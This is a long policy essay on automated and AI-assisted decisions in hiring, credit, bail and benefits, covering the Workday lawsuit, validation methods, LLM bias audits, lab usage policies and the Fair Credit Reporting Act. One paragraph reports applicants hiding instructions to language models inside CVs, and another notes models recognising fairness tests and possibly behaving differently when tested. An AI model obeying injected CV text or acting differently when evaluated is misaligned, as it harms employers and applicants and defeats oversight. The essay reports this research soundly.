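A lawsuit against Workday, an American maker of personnel software, may decide whether a vendor shares the employer's duty. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, often within minutes. He sued Workday in February 2023 without naming any employer as a defendant. Workday's tools were built for hiring, not adapted from another use, but the case raises the same question of how to divide responsibility between a tool's maker and its user.

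Workday replied that it was a software vendor, not an employer or employment agency, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected part of that defence. Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of one, and Lin held that Workday could be an agent because its software allegedly took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 nationwide to join together in an age-discrimination claim. Workday said its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue.

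The dispute over evidence shows why outsiders find these tools so hard to check. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the data was privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected it to give legal advice. Beeler also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data. Yet when the plaintiffs had asked customers for that data, some had told them to get it from Workday.

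Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm that advises employers, recommend that companies put lawyers in charge of bias testing so that it stays privileged. That is sensible advice for a defendant, but it lets a company advertise that it tests for bias while keeping the data secret. Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools. The EEOC now plans to abolish the main annual report of this kind, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

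On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's employment law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that she held that a vendor is directly liable under this law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customer is liable. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the two sides were still gathering evidence. None of these rulings decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

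One weakness of the agency theory is that an agent normally acts under someone else's control, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run. Chang (2026) answers in *Algorithm as Agent* that the employer keeps the right to control the work even if it rarely uses that right. The employer can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. The first three powers are persuasive evidence of control because they affect individual decisions, but the power to end the contract proves little, since any customer can drop a supplier.

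Chang would hold vendors liable when their software significantly influences the decision, but not when they merely supply a tool, such as a database with no scoring. This distinction works for Workday, but it would probably exempt many component makers. A company that sells a data field to the developer of a screening tool does not recommend or reject anyone, even if that field makes the tool unfair. If courts adopt Chang's distinction, the developer that assembles the components will be responsible for them.

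### What adequate proof would contain

*Validation* can mean many kinds of study, so a buyer needs to know which ones to ask for. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) sets three minimum conditions for using an algorithm in a serious decision. The algorithm must predict what its users think it predicts (validity), its goals and behaviour must fit the values of the people it affects (value alignment), and its results must stay consistent across users, times and conditions (reliability). Validity comes first because a model that predicts arrests fairly may still be unfair when used to predict crime.

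Coston and colleagues take several more specific tests from social science. *Face validity* means only that a measure looks right, so passing this test proves almost nothing, though failing it is a reason to reject the measure. *Convergent validity* means that the measure agrees with another measure of the same thing, and *discriminant validity* means that it is unrelated to things it should not measure. Early tests of social intelligence had trouble showing discriminant validity because their scores closely tracked general mental alertness. A score has *predictive validity* if it forecasts a related later outcome. A result has *external validity* if it holds for people, places and times outside the study.

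A child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows how such a test can help when the target is imperfect. The tool predicts whether officials will remove a child from home, which depends partly on the officials themselves. Its developers found that children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury. This is better evidence than predicting removals alone, because the agency does not decide which children are injured. It is still incomplete, since much neglect never leads to a hospital visit. Coston and colleagues also warn that a second measure may share the first one's faults.

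Their conditions are useful when a tool is put to a new use because they separate failures that a single accuracy figure would hide. For instance, the personality scores failed on reliability, while the health-cost score predicted cost well but failed on validity. Coston and colleagues propose questions for developers and agencies to discuss before building anything, including whether to build it at all. They do not say how good the answers must be, and an agency that wants the tool can answer them in the tool's favor.

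Medical researchers have argued about how often to repeat *external validation*, the traditional test in which they try a finished model on patients from somewhere else. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *All models are local* (2023) that passing this test once or twice is not enough. Researchers often choose the outside data because it is available, and the result applies only to the hospital and period the data came from. Some inputs also describe how a hospital works, such as when staff order a test, and these vary even between hospitals with similar patients.

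The main example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large medical software company, sold it to hundreds of American hospitals and reported an AUC of up to 0.83, based on data from three health systems. Later studies elsewhere found an AUC of 0.60 to 0.64. Epic then said it would adapt a new version to each hospital's patients.

Youssef and colleagues recommend *recurring local validation*, which means testing a model at each site before use and again at intervals. A hospital can first run the model in "silent mode", recording its predictions without showing them to doctors, and compare them with what happens to the patients. The approach comes from the software industry, where engineers routinely monitor models after release, as the companies that made the early marketing and operations tools did.

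Silent mode works less well outside hospitals. A hospital can see whether each patient develops sepsis, although treatment can change the result. A court or lender that runs a model silently still can't learn how the people it detains or refuses would have behaved if it had released them or lent to them. Small employers also have too few hires to test a score quickly. By the usual statistical formula, an employer needs about 85 hires to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between a score and job performance. An employer that fills 20 such jobs a year would wait more than four years, so small employers would have to pool their data or use a study done elsewhere, under conditions like those in the Guidelines.

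Repeating a study also cannot correct a poorly chosen prediction target, because a score that predicts spending instead of illness could pass the same test every year.

### The argument against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues go further than asking for better studies. They use *predictive optimization* to mean using machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and making decisions about them on that basis. Their argument runs as follows:

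1. Developers justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient, and the public has accepted them on that basis. A system must therefore at least live up to those claims to be legitimate.
2. Seven recurring problems undermine the claims.
3. The problems come from the ordinary steps of building and using such a model, so technical repairs cannot remove them without giving up what made the approach attractive.
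4. All seven appear in eight important real systems, including COMPAS, HireVue and the health-cost tool.
5. New systems of this kind will therefore probably have the same problems, and developers and users should have to show otherwise before going ahead.

Some of the seven problems concern the prediction. What the model predicts may not match the goal, the people being scored may differ from those in the data the model was built on, and many social outcomes are hard to predict with any method. The model's errors may also fall more heavily on one group, and no adjustment can fully remove that disparity. The other problems arise when someone acts on the score. A student may have a high risk of dropping out because the family is moving to another city, and extra tutoring would not help. People also change their behaviour to get a better score, and a proper system of appeals costs money that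 the software was supposed to save.

The first premise is hard to reject because it holds developers only to their own claims. The fourth has less support than the result alone suggests. Wang and colleagues found 47 examples in a search of 387 articles, papers and web pages, then picked eight that were consequential, still in use and well documented. They checked each of the eight for seven problems. In 34 of the 56 cases, including all seven for a life insurance tool, the evidence was only partial or came from a related system or the researchers' own analysis. They attribute the gaps mostly to companies' secrecy, which is plausible, but a lack of information about a system is not evidence that it fails.

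The third premise is also open to doubt. A developer can choose a better target, as the health-cost tool's maker did in an experiment that removed most of the measured gap. Wang and colleagues accept that such changes help, but say the changes move a system away from pure predictive optimization. If every improvement counts as a departure from the category, the claim that the category cannot be repaired is true partly by definition.

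They argue for a presumption against these tools rather than a ban, and offer 27 questions for developers to answer. They accept that a travel agency could use the same technique to choose whom to send holiday offers, because a mistake there matters little. The need for justification rises with the harm a decision can do and falls when people can go elsewhere, so the travel agency's model would need a justification as soon as a lender adopted it. However, the argument covers only some of the tools that have made such moves. PredPol predicts places rather than individuals, and Robodebt used arithmetic rather than machine learning, so both fall outside the definition.

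### Compared with human judgement

Wang and colleagues also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. Their critics can use that concession against them, because people make errors too. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with statistical ones, mostly in medicine and psychology. Statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly worse in 6% to 16%.

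In hiring, Nathan Kuncel and three colleagues reviewed studies in 2013 in which experts and a formula had used the same information about candidates. The formula's predictions correlated on average 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 for the experts' overall judgements. The formulas were mostly simple, so this result supports scoring relevant facts consistently more than using complex software.

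The best-known study of bail is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues. They trained a model on arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013 to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, the risk that judges had to consider under state law. In a simulation, using the model's ranking could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. The researchers found such gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities in detention.

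These figures required estimating what detained defendants would have done if released, a difficulty called the selective labels problem. The researchers checked the estimate using differences in how often judges released defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and strict judges with similar cases release 80. The model picks the 10 riskiest of the 90 for detention, and the researchers compare the remaining 80 with the 80 released by the strict judges. Everyone in both groups was released, so their outcomes are on record. The researchers found fewer failures to appear under the model's choices than under the strict judges'. The check assumes that the judges received similar cases and were about equally good at using information missing from the data.

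This is strong evidence that judges were misjudging risk, but it does not show what would happen if a court adopted the model. Judges can ignore a score. Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions from 2011. Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly, that the rise faded as judges returned to their old habits, and that missed court dates and crime did not fall. The simulation also does not compare detention with other ways of getting people to court, such as sending them reminders.

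Kleinberg and others argued that some decisions need only a good prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know if it will rain, and carrying one does not change the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem like this among their examples. Bail comes closer than most, since a defendant in jail cannot miss a hearing by running away. But a detained person can also lose a job or a home, and a forecast of missed hearings leaves those harms out.

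The evidence on human judgement therefore weakens the case for requiring proof only from those who use models. If a court must abandon a model because nobody has justified it, decisions go back to judges whose accuracy may also be unmeasured. Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives, such as simple published rules or lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, but they do not show that these would make fewer serious errors. Their opponents mostly compare accuracy, which does not address whether people can challenge a decision, who chose the target, or whether the decision should depend on a prediction at all.

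A good result for one model also does not show that another will work. The New York model used local records to predict the outcome that judges were supposed to consider, but a tool moved to a new use may rely on records from another place and predict a different outcome. HART predicted only slightly better than Durham's officers. An agency can compare its own tool with its staff by recording what they would decide before they see any scores. Durham did this only after it had begun using the tool.

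## How are general-purpose models entering these decisions, and how well do they do?

A *general-purpose model* can do many tasks, and its developer doesn't sell it for any particular one. The main examples are large language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them to predict the next word in a large collection of text and then adjust them to follow instructions. They don't pick loan repayment or job performance as the target variable, or define which borrowers or applicants the training data should represent. To use such a model on loan applications, a lender only has to write a *prompt*, the text that tells the model what to do.

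Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used the same five models to shortlist job applicants, approve consumer credit and decide which emergency patients needed urgent attention, changing only the instructions and the files. The models shortlisted 56% of the applicants, approved 56% of the borrowers and escalated 36% of the patients. Each share implies a threshold, but nobody had chosen that threshold by weighing false positives against missed cases.

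A lender needs records of past loans to build an ordinary credit score, and it can use some of those records to test the score. An organisation can prompt a language model without any such records, so it can start using the model with nothing to check its answers against.

### Three ways in

Many employers get a language model as part of software they already use. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes recruitment products that extract skills and work histories from CVs, or that assess candidates against qualifications a recruiter has approved. The vendor chooses the model and writes the prompts, and the employer may not know the details of either.

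Other organisations configure a model themselves by connecting it to their own documents and writing their own instructions, as Nevada's employment department did for unemployment appeals. Some also fine-tune it on past cases.

An employee can also paste a CV or a case file into a chatbot. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, cite anecdotal evidence that individual recruiters do this without their employer's approval. They also suspect that many small companies and government agencies use language models for hiring without adapting them, but business secrecy makes reliable figures hard to get. When an employee acts alone, there is no purchase to review, and the applicant is unlikely to find out that a model was used.

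### What is in use

Surveys do not show how many lenders use language models to judge applications. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 38% of mortgage lenders used some form of AI in 2024. Of those, 63% relied on outside products for work such as sorting documents, underwriting and scoring risk. These figures include older kinds of machine learning, and they do not separate minor uses, such as sorting payslips, from much larger ones, such as recommending a refusal.

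Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses language models for narrower tasks. Its slides describe a live system that reads about 22,000 letters a day to find claimants who may be vulnerable, and a project to improve an older tool with a language model (DWP). The older tool matches the condition a claimant types into a form with an official list, for claims to Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work.

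The original version compared spellings and found the right match only 35% of the time, according to GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions*. The department now reports 87%. An agent checks the match and decides the claim, so the remaining errors, about one match in eight, do little harm if agents catch them. DWP also considered language models for *Urgent Journal Messages*, a tool that flags messages needing a quick reply, but was not using them, according to its record for the tool.

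Police use language models to draft reports. Axon, an American maker of body cameras, has sold Draft One since 2024. It drafts a police report from a camera's audio, and the officer then edits and signs it. Prosecutors and judges may rely on the report when they decide on charges or bail. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, found that Draft One did not keep the original draft, so nobody could later tell which words the officer had changed.

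### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada planned the most direct use of a language model in a benefits decision. When someone appeals against an unemployment benefit ruling, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and writes a decision. In 2024 the state announced that a Google system would analyse the hearing transcript and recommend a decision to the referee, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) explains that the state chose Vertex AI Studio, a general Google service that customers configure for their own tasks.

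The employment department entered the tool for an award the following year. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025) claims that the tool cut the time to reach a decision by up to 75% and made decisions more consistent. But in March 2026 the department was still preparing to launch it "in the coming weeks", according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The department had been testing the tool on old appeals, so the 75% cannot describe its effect on live cases.

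In those tests, the tool had made serious errors, sometimes citing the wrong Nevada law and failing to use all the documents in a case. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said both problems had been fixed and that getting accurate rulings had taken much longer than expected. A later opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, *Wrong answers, faster*, described the tool as rolled out, but that does not establish how many appeals the tool has handled or how well.

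Google's contract requires at least 90% of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. At exactly 90%, 100 of every 1,000 draft rulings would be wrong. If referees caught 70 of those, 30 claimants or former employers would still get a wrong ruling. The 90% figure also means little without a comparison. If claimants lost 80% of appeals, for example, a program that always ruled against them would be right 80% of the time without using any facts from the cases.

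The promised time savings are uncertain too. The tool takes about five minutes, and a referee's review adds 10 to 30 minutes. Without the tool, a case takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The new process should speed up long cases if the referee doesn't have to reread everything, but it could slow down the shortest ones. A referee can save more time by checking less, but that would let errors through.

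Claimants do not have to consent to the tool's use. By contrast, Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs (DVA) planned a voluntary trial for early 2026 of an AI system that would read claims documents for staff. Members of Canada's benefits tribunal, the Social Security Tribunal, do not use AI to analyse evidence or make decisions, according to its publication *The Social Security Tribunal's use of AI*.

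### A controlled trial in Colorado

Colorado's labour department tested a more modest tool before adopting it. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an official called an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. Researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on 46,000 examples based on past cases to suggest topics and draft those questions. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool on old claims.

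Eight adjudicators alternated between weeks with and without the tool and produced 788 sets of questions in total. Six of the department's quality reviewers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but it saved them an average of four seconds a case, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers saw no clear improvement in quality. The average number of questions rose from 3.8 to 4.3. On difficult cases, editing the drafts took up the time the adjudicators had saved.

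Comparing the model with past practice would have made it look much better. Reviewers preferred its unedited drafts to the questions sent in the original case 54% of the time, and preferred the original questions 31% of the time. But they also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the original ones, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or may have taken more care because they had no backlog and knew that researchers were watching. Without a control group, the department could have credited the model with an improvement that people achieved on their own.

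The tool may still help less experienced staff. Two adjudicators said it often gave them new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with it. A finding based on two people needs a larger trial. The project remains a pilot and won an award in the pilot category, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool*.

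### Names on CVs

Early tests of language technology in hiring found large differences between groups. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three *text-embedding models*, which convert a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Developers built these models largely for search. Wilson and Caliskan used them to rank more than 500 CVs by similarity to job descriptions, changing only the names. CVs with names associated with white people ranked higher in 85.1% of the tests, and those with women's names ranked higher in only 11.1%.

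More recent audits have mostly tested models that read a CV and give an answer. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real American vacancies. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their name was associated with Black or white people. The models had to decide whether to offer a candidate a phone interview.

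GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for white-associated names than for Black-associated names. That is slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that a large field experiment found among human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overshot and then came closer to neutrality. Their results fit that explanation, but they did not test it.

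Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models available in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for differences by race or gender. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using 12 basic profiles in each field and 40 names. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned tests showed a difference after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

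A model might behave better when a test is obvious. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models one profile under four names, the models always ranked the four as equal. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers therefore also mixed the names with profiles of varying quality. The models volunteered that description for only 2% of these requests, and there was still no detectable penalty. In hiring, the study was large enough to rule out an average loss of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four, but in lending it could not rule out a somewhat larger loss.

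The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. The first candidate on the list gained 0.11 places on average. Roy and colleagues also found an order effect when they asked four models to choose between two CVs, though they found little or no bias linked to race, ethnicity or Indian caste names. An employer can reduce the effect by running each comparison in both orders, but someone who pastes two CVs into a chatbot is unlikely to do so.

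These results are favourable, and they are better evidence about current models than the 2024 study. The older problem may still affect some products, because a recruitment system may use an embedding model to search thousands of CVs before another model reads any of them. The audits also changed little besides names, though an applicant's address, university or career break can also reveal group membership.

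### Choosing the better candidate

A model can treat all groups equally and still choose badly. Castleman and colleagues tested this with 186 job descriptions and pairs of artificial CVs. One CV in each pair had all the other's relevant qualifications plus one to three more, so the right choice was clear. The model could pick a candidate or decline to choose.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate at least 98% of the time when the candidates differed by three qualifications. When they differed by one, GPT-5 did so in 83% to 90% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 87% to 93%, depending on which model had written the CVs. Llama 3.3 70B did so in only 44% to 50%. In most failures, the model refused to choose, which does less harm if a person then looks at both CVs. On real CVs, the models' success rate was about nine percentage points lower on average. Newer models have replaced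 most of those tested and may do better.

Castleman and colleagues call this "criterion validity", but they use the term differently from the US hiring Guidelines. Their test measures whether a model can identify which CV better matches an advertisement, not whether the qualifications in the advertisement predict good work. They describe success on the test as necessary but not sufficient.

How well a model screens candidates also depends on the form of answer an employer asks for. Roy and colleagues compared six formats on 210 CVs for 14 jobs and found that numerical scores generally separated stronger and weaker candidates better than pass-or-fail answers did. An employer who tests a model with scores and then switches to pass or fail has therefore not tested the model as it is being used.

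An applicant can also hide instructions to a language model in a CV, which would not work against a points system. In Roy and colleagues' tests, such instructions succeeded about 96% of the time against an unprotected system. Clearly separating the CV from the employer's instructions, and stating who could change the rules, cut this to below 6%. Someone using an ordinary chatbot would have to add that protection.

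### Mortgages and the reasons for refusal

Agarwal and colleagues tested four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a second version of each application by replacing the neighbourhood's details with those of a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same.

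Three of the four models refused the original version significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the others. This is a serious failure, but the prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, which a careful lender would leave out. The models were also much smaller and older than the best available in 2026.

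Llama 3.1 8B was also the model that most favoured Black-associated names in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, even though it appeared to penalise minority neighbourhoods in lending. An audit of a model in hiring is therefore poor evidence of how it will treat borrowers.

The fourth model, Mistral 7B, refused the two versions at nearly the same rate. But when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version. Borrowers use these reasons to decide what to fix before applying again. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help. Across the models, they widened the gap in use of the reason "Other", which gives the borrower nothing to correct.

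### When a language model writes the prediction tool

An analyst may also ask a language model to build a conventional risk model rather than score people itself. Zhang and Coston (2026) tested this use in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* by asking 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts outcomes from past records in child welfare, health care and employment support.

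In the child-welfare task, hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report about a child. They need to know how likely the child is to be reported again within six months *if they do not investigate*. Past records include both investigated children, who may have received help, and children who were not investigated. Suppose there are 100 similar children, half of them investigated. If 10% of the investigated children and 30% of the others are reported again, a model trained on all 100 will predict 20%, although the risk without an investigation is 30%.

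One remedy is to train only on children whose cases were not investigated. This works if the records contain everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, and if some children similar to those investigated were not investigated themselves. In the health and employment tasks, which had the same structure, the correct targets were a patient's costs without extra care and a jobseeker's earnings without training.

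Zhang and Coston varied how much guidance they gave and collected 9,240 responses. The table shows how often the code estimated the correct target.

| Task | Earlier models, no guidance | Earlier models, situation explained | Newer models, no guidance | Newer models, situation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 51% | 23% | 100% |
| Health care | 0% | 57% | 2% | 99% |
| Employment | 20% | 51% | 78% | 99% |

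*Share of responses whose code estimated the outcome without intervention. The newer models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Source: Zhang and Coston.*

In the child-welfare and health tasks, even the newer models usually predicted the outcome under past decisions when they had no guidance. They almost never made this error when given a plain description of how the intervention affected outcomes and when staff would use the predictions. The models may have done better on the employment task because its dataset is well known and researchers often use it to teach this problem.

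The explanations that came with the code were not a reliable guide to what it did. When given no guidance, the newer models mentioned the problem in the text but did not solve it in the code in 57% of their child-welfare responses. Most of these responses warned the user about the gap, so an analyst who read them carefully could have corrected it, but analysts may not do so. Zhang and Coston cite a study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that researchers had randomly assigned their AI assistant to favour.

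The study covered only one kind of target error. In the health task, code that passed the test still predicted cost, which Obermeyer and colleagues had shown to be a poor measure of illness. The researchers also judged the code without running it, mostly with another language model whose ratings they checked against their own.

### Stated probabilities

A language model can estimate a person's risk of default when asked, but the threshold rule works only if that number is calibrated. André Cruz, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner tested 17 models in 2024. They turned US census records into short descriptions and asked multiple-choice questions about each person, such as whether they had a high income. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so the researchers could read its risk estimate from the probabilities of the answers.

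The estimates ranked people fairly well but were badly calibrated. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, gave probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Asking these models to state a probability in words produced much better calibration.

Overconfidence does the most harm where the threshold is high. In the earlier benefits example, an agency should stop a payment only if the probability of fraud is above 91%. Suppose a model gives each claimant in a group a 95% probability of fraud, when only 70% of them are committing it. The agency would stop all their payments, although the true probability is well below the threshold. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a user can find out only by comparing the models' probabilities with outcomes for similar people.

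Zhang and Coston also cite tests with mixed results. Mallari and colleagues found that language models generally predicted reoffending less well than people or traditional models. Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on summaries of caseworkers' notes could improve both accuracy and fairness in predicting housing placements. Language models have an advantage with free text because older tools could make little use of it.

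### Why benchmark scores do not settle the matter

Benchmarks that rank language models mostly use questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and a better model can score closer to 100% on them. Whether a borrower will repay depends partly on future events, such as losing a job, so no model can predict repayment with 100% accuracy. A benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model expresses uncertainty about people.

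*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* argues more broadly that accuracy figures, for generative AI as well as older methods, leave out what staff do with the predictions. In Colorado's trial, for example, a model that wrote good questions by itself did not improve adjudicators' questions.

General ability still matters: larger and newer models were generally better at picking the stronger candidate in Castleman and colleagues' tests, and made much better use of a short explanation in Zhang and Coston's. A high benchmark score is a reason to try a model, but the organisation still needs local validation of the prompt, model version and answer format it will use.

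### One model behind many decisions

When employers use different methods, a qualified applicant whom one wrongly rejects may succeed with another. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are unrelated, only one qualified applicant in 100,000 will be rejected by all five. If they all use the same model in the same way, as many as one in ten could be rejected by all five, because each employer would reject the same people.

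Real employers fall somewhere in between, because their prompts and vacancies differ. Choosing another vendor may not help much, since two vendors can build on the same model. Different models also make similar mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and three colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of the more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies. Castleman and colleagues also found CV errors that more than half of their nine models shared.

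A shared model can be an advantage in benefits decisions. A claimant usually has only one agency to apply to, and two people with the same facts should get the same answer whoever handles the claim. One model is also easier to test and correct than hundreds of officials. These advantages depend on someone checking the model for errors, because staff who all use the same tool are less likely to disagree in ways that reveal its mistakes.

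### What the laboratories allow

The main AI laboratories restrict such automated decisions in their usage policies, which they revise often. Google's December 2024 policy prohibits automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in fields such as employment, finance and social welfare, unless a human supervises them. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, credit, essential government services and law enforcement. It also bans using only a profile or personal traits to predict that someone will commit a crime.

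Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review the output in areas such as employment and finance, and requires the user to disclose that AI was involved. These requirements apply to consumer services but not to dealings between businesses, so a screening tool sold to an employer may fall outside them. The policy also bans using Anthropic's models to decide on parole or sentencing.

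All three companies rely on human review in hiring and lending, and none of these clauses requires evidence that the model's judgements are accurate. Nevada's plan would satisfy Google's clause even if the drafts were poor, because a referee signs each ruling.

Little is known about how the companies enforce these rules. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on banned accounts deal mostly with hacking, fraud and covert influence campaigns. The companies usually see only the request, and a request to assess a CV looks the same whether a recruiter will read the answer carefully or reject the applicant at once. They see even less when an organisation downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, as Colorado did to protect claimants' data.

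## What happened when earlier rules attached duties to the use?

Since 1970 the United States has regulated some information about people according to how others use it. A company that sells an advertiser a file on someone's address, hobbies and debts may have few legal duties, but it has many if it sells the same file to an employer. The EU's AI Act also sorts systems by use, so the American record is evidence of how well such rules catch a change of use.

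These rules can fail in three ways. The legal definition may not cover the use, the user may decide that its case falls outside the definition, or nobody may check whether users comply. A better definition solves only the first problem.

### When information becomes a "consumer report"

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 applies to "consumer reports". Under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, information has to meet three conditions to count as one:

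1. It concerns a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life.
2. Someone uses it, expects to use it or collected it as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or certain other things, such as a government licence.
3. It comes from a "consumer reporting agency", a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on people, for a fee, in order to supply consumer reports to others.

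Almost any personal detail meets the first condition, so whether the Act applies usually depends on the second. A data broker's list of keen gardeners is not a consumer report if the broker sells it only to seed companies. But if the broker offers the list to employers as a way to judge applicants, the Act applies, because the broker expects them to use it for hiring. The information only has to be "a factor" in the decision, so an employer cannot escape the Act by calling a report "decision support".

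The definition works less well when the buyer changes the use without telling the seller, because the third condition depends on the seller's purpose. If an employer secretly screens applicants with the gardening list, the broker can argue that it never meant to supply consumer reports and so is not a consumer reporting agency. The Act also excludes a company's reports of its own dealings with a customer.

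When the Act does apply, the agency must find out who each buyer is and have the buyer certify what the report is for. It must also follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". A lender or employer that turns someone down because of a report must tell that person and name the agency. The person can then see the file and dispute mistakes, which the agency must normally investigate within 30 days. Employers must also get an applicant's written permission before obtaining a report, and give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it.

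These duties cover the accuracy of the facts in a file, but not the accuracy of the predictions people make from them. A credit bureau must take care that a reported late payment really happened, but for decades employers could comply with the Act without evidence that late payments predict poor work.

### Spokeo's profiles for recruiters

Spokeo, a California data broker, merged details from hundreds of sources, including social networks, into profiles that could show a person's address, marital status, hobbies, ethnicity and religion. According to the complaint in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Spokeo, Inc* (2012), the company had sold profiles to recruiters and background-screening firms since at least 2008. It put a "recruiters" tab on its home page, bought search advertising aimed at people who screen applicants, and urged recruiters to "Explore Beyond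 the Resume".

In 2010 Spokeo changed its terms of service to state that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that customers must not use its profiles for purposes covered by the Act. The government argued that this was not enough, because Spokeo had not cut off the recruiters who had already signed up or made sure they stopped using the profiles to judge applicants. Whether the Act applies depends on how the profiles are used and are expected to be used, and Spokeo's advertising was evidence of both. If a disclaimer were enough, any broker could sell to recruiters and avoid the Act by adding a sentence to its website.

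Spokeo agreed to pay $800,000 to settle the case, which the FTC described as its first about selling internet and social media data for job screening. The agency alleged that Spokeo did not check who its users were or why they wanted the profiles, did not ensure that the profiles were accurate, and did not tell buyers that they had duties to the people they rejected.

Spokeo settled without admitting a violation, so the court did not have to decide whether its profiles were consumer reports. In a separate lawsuit brought by Thomas Robins, who said his profile was wrong, the appeals court assumed without deciding that Spokeo was a consumer reporting agency, according to the ruling reprinted in *Cert Petition Appendices* (2017). A later order by the trial judge in *Robins v. Spokeo*, Wright (2019), set out a statement for users to accept, promising not to use Spokeo to decide who is eligible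 for credit, jobs or housing. A promise from each user is stronger than a notice in the terms of service, but Spokeo still has to trust users to keep it.

### Where the Act has worked

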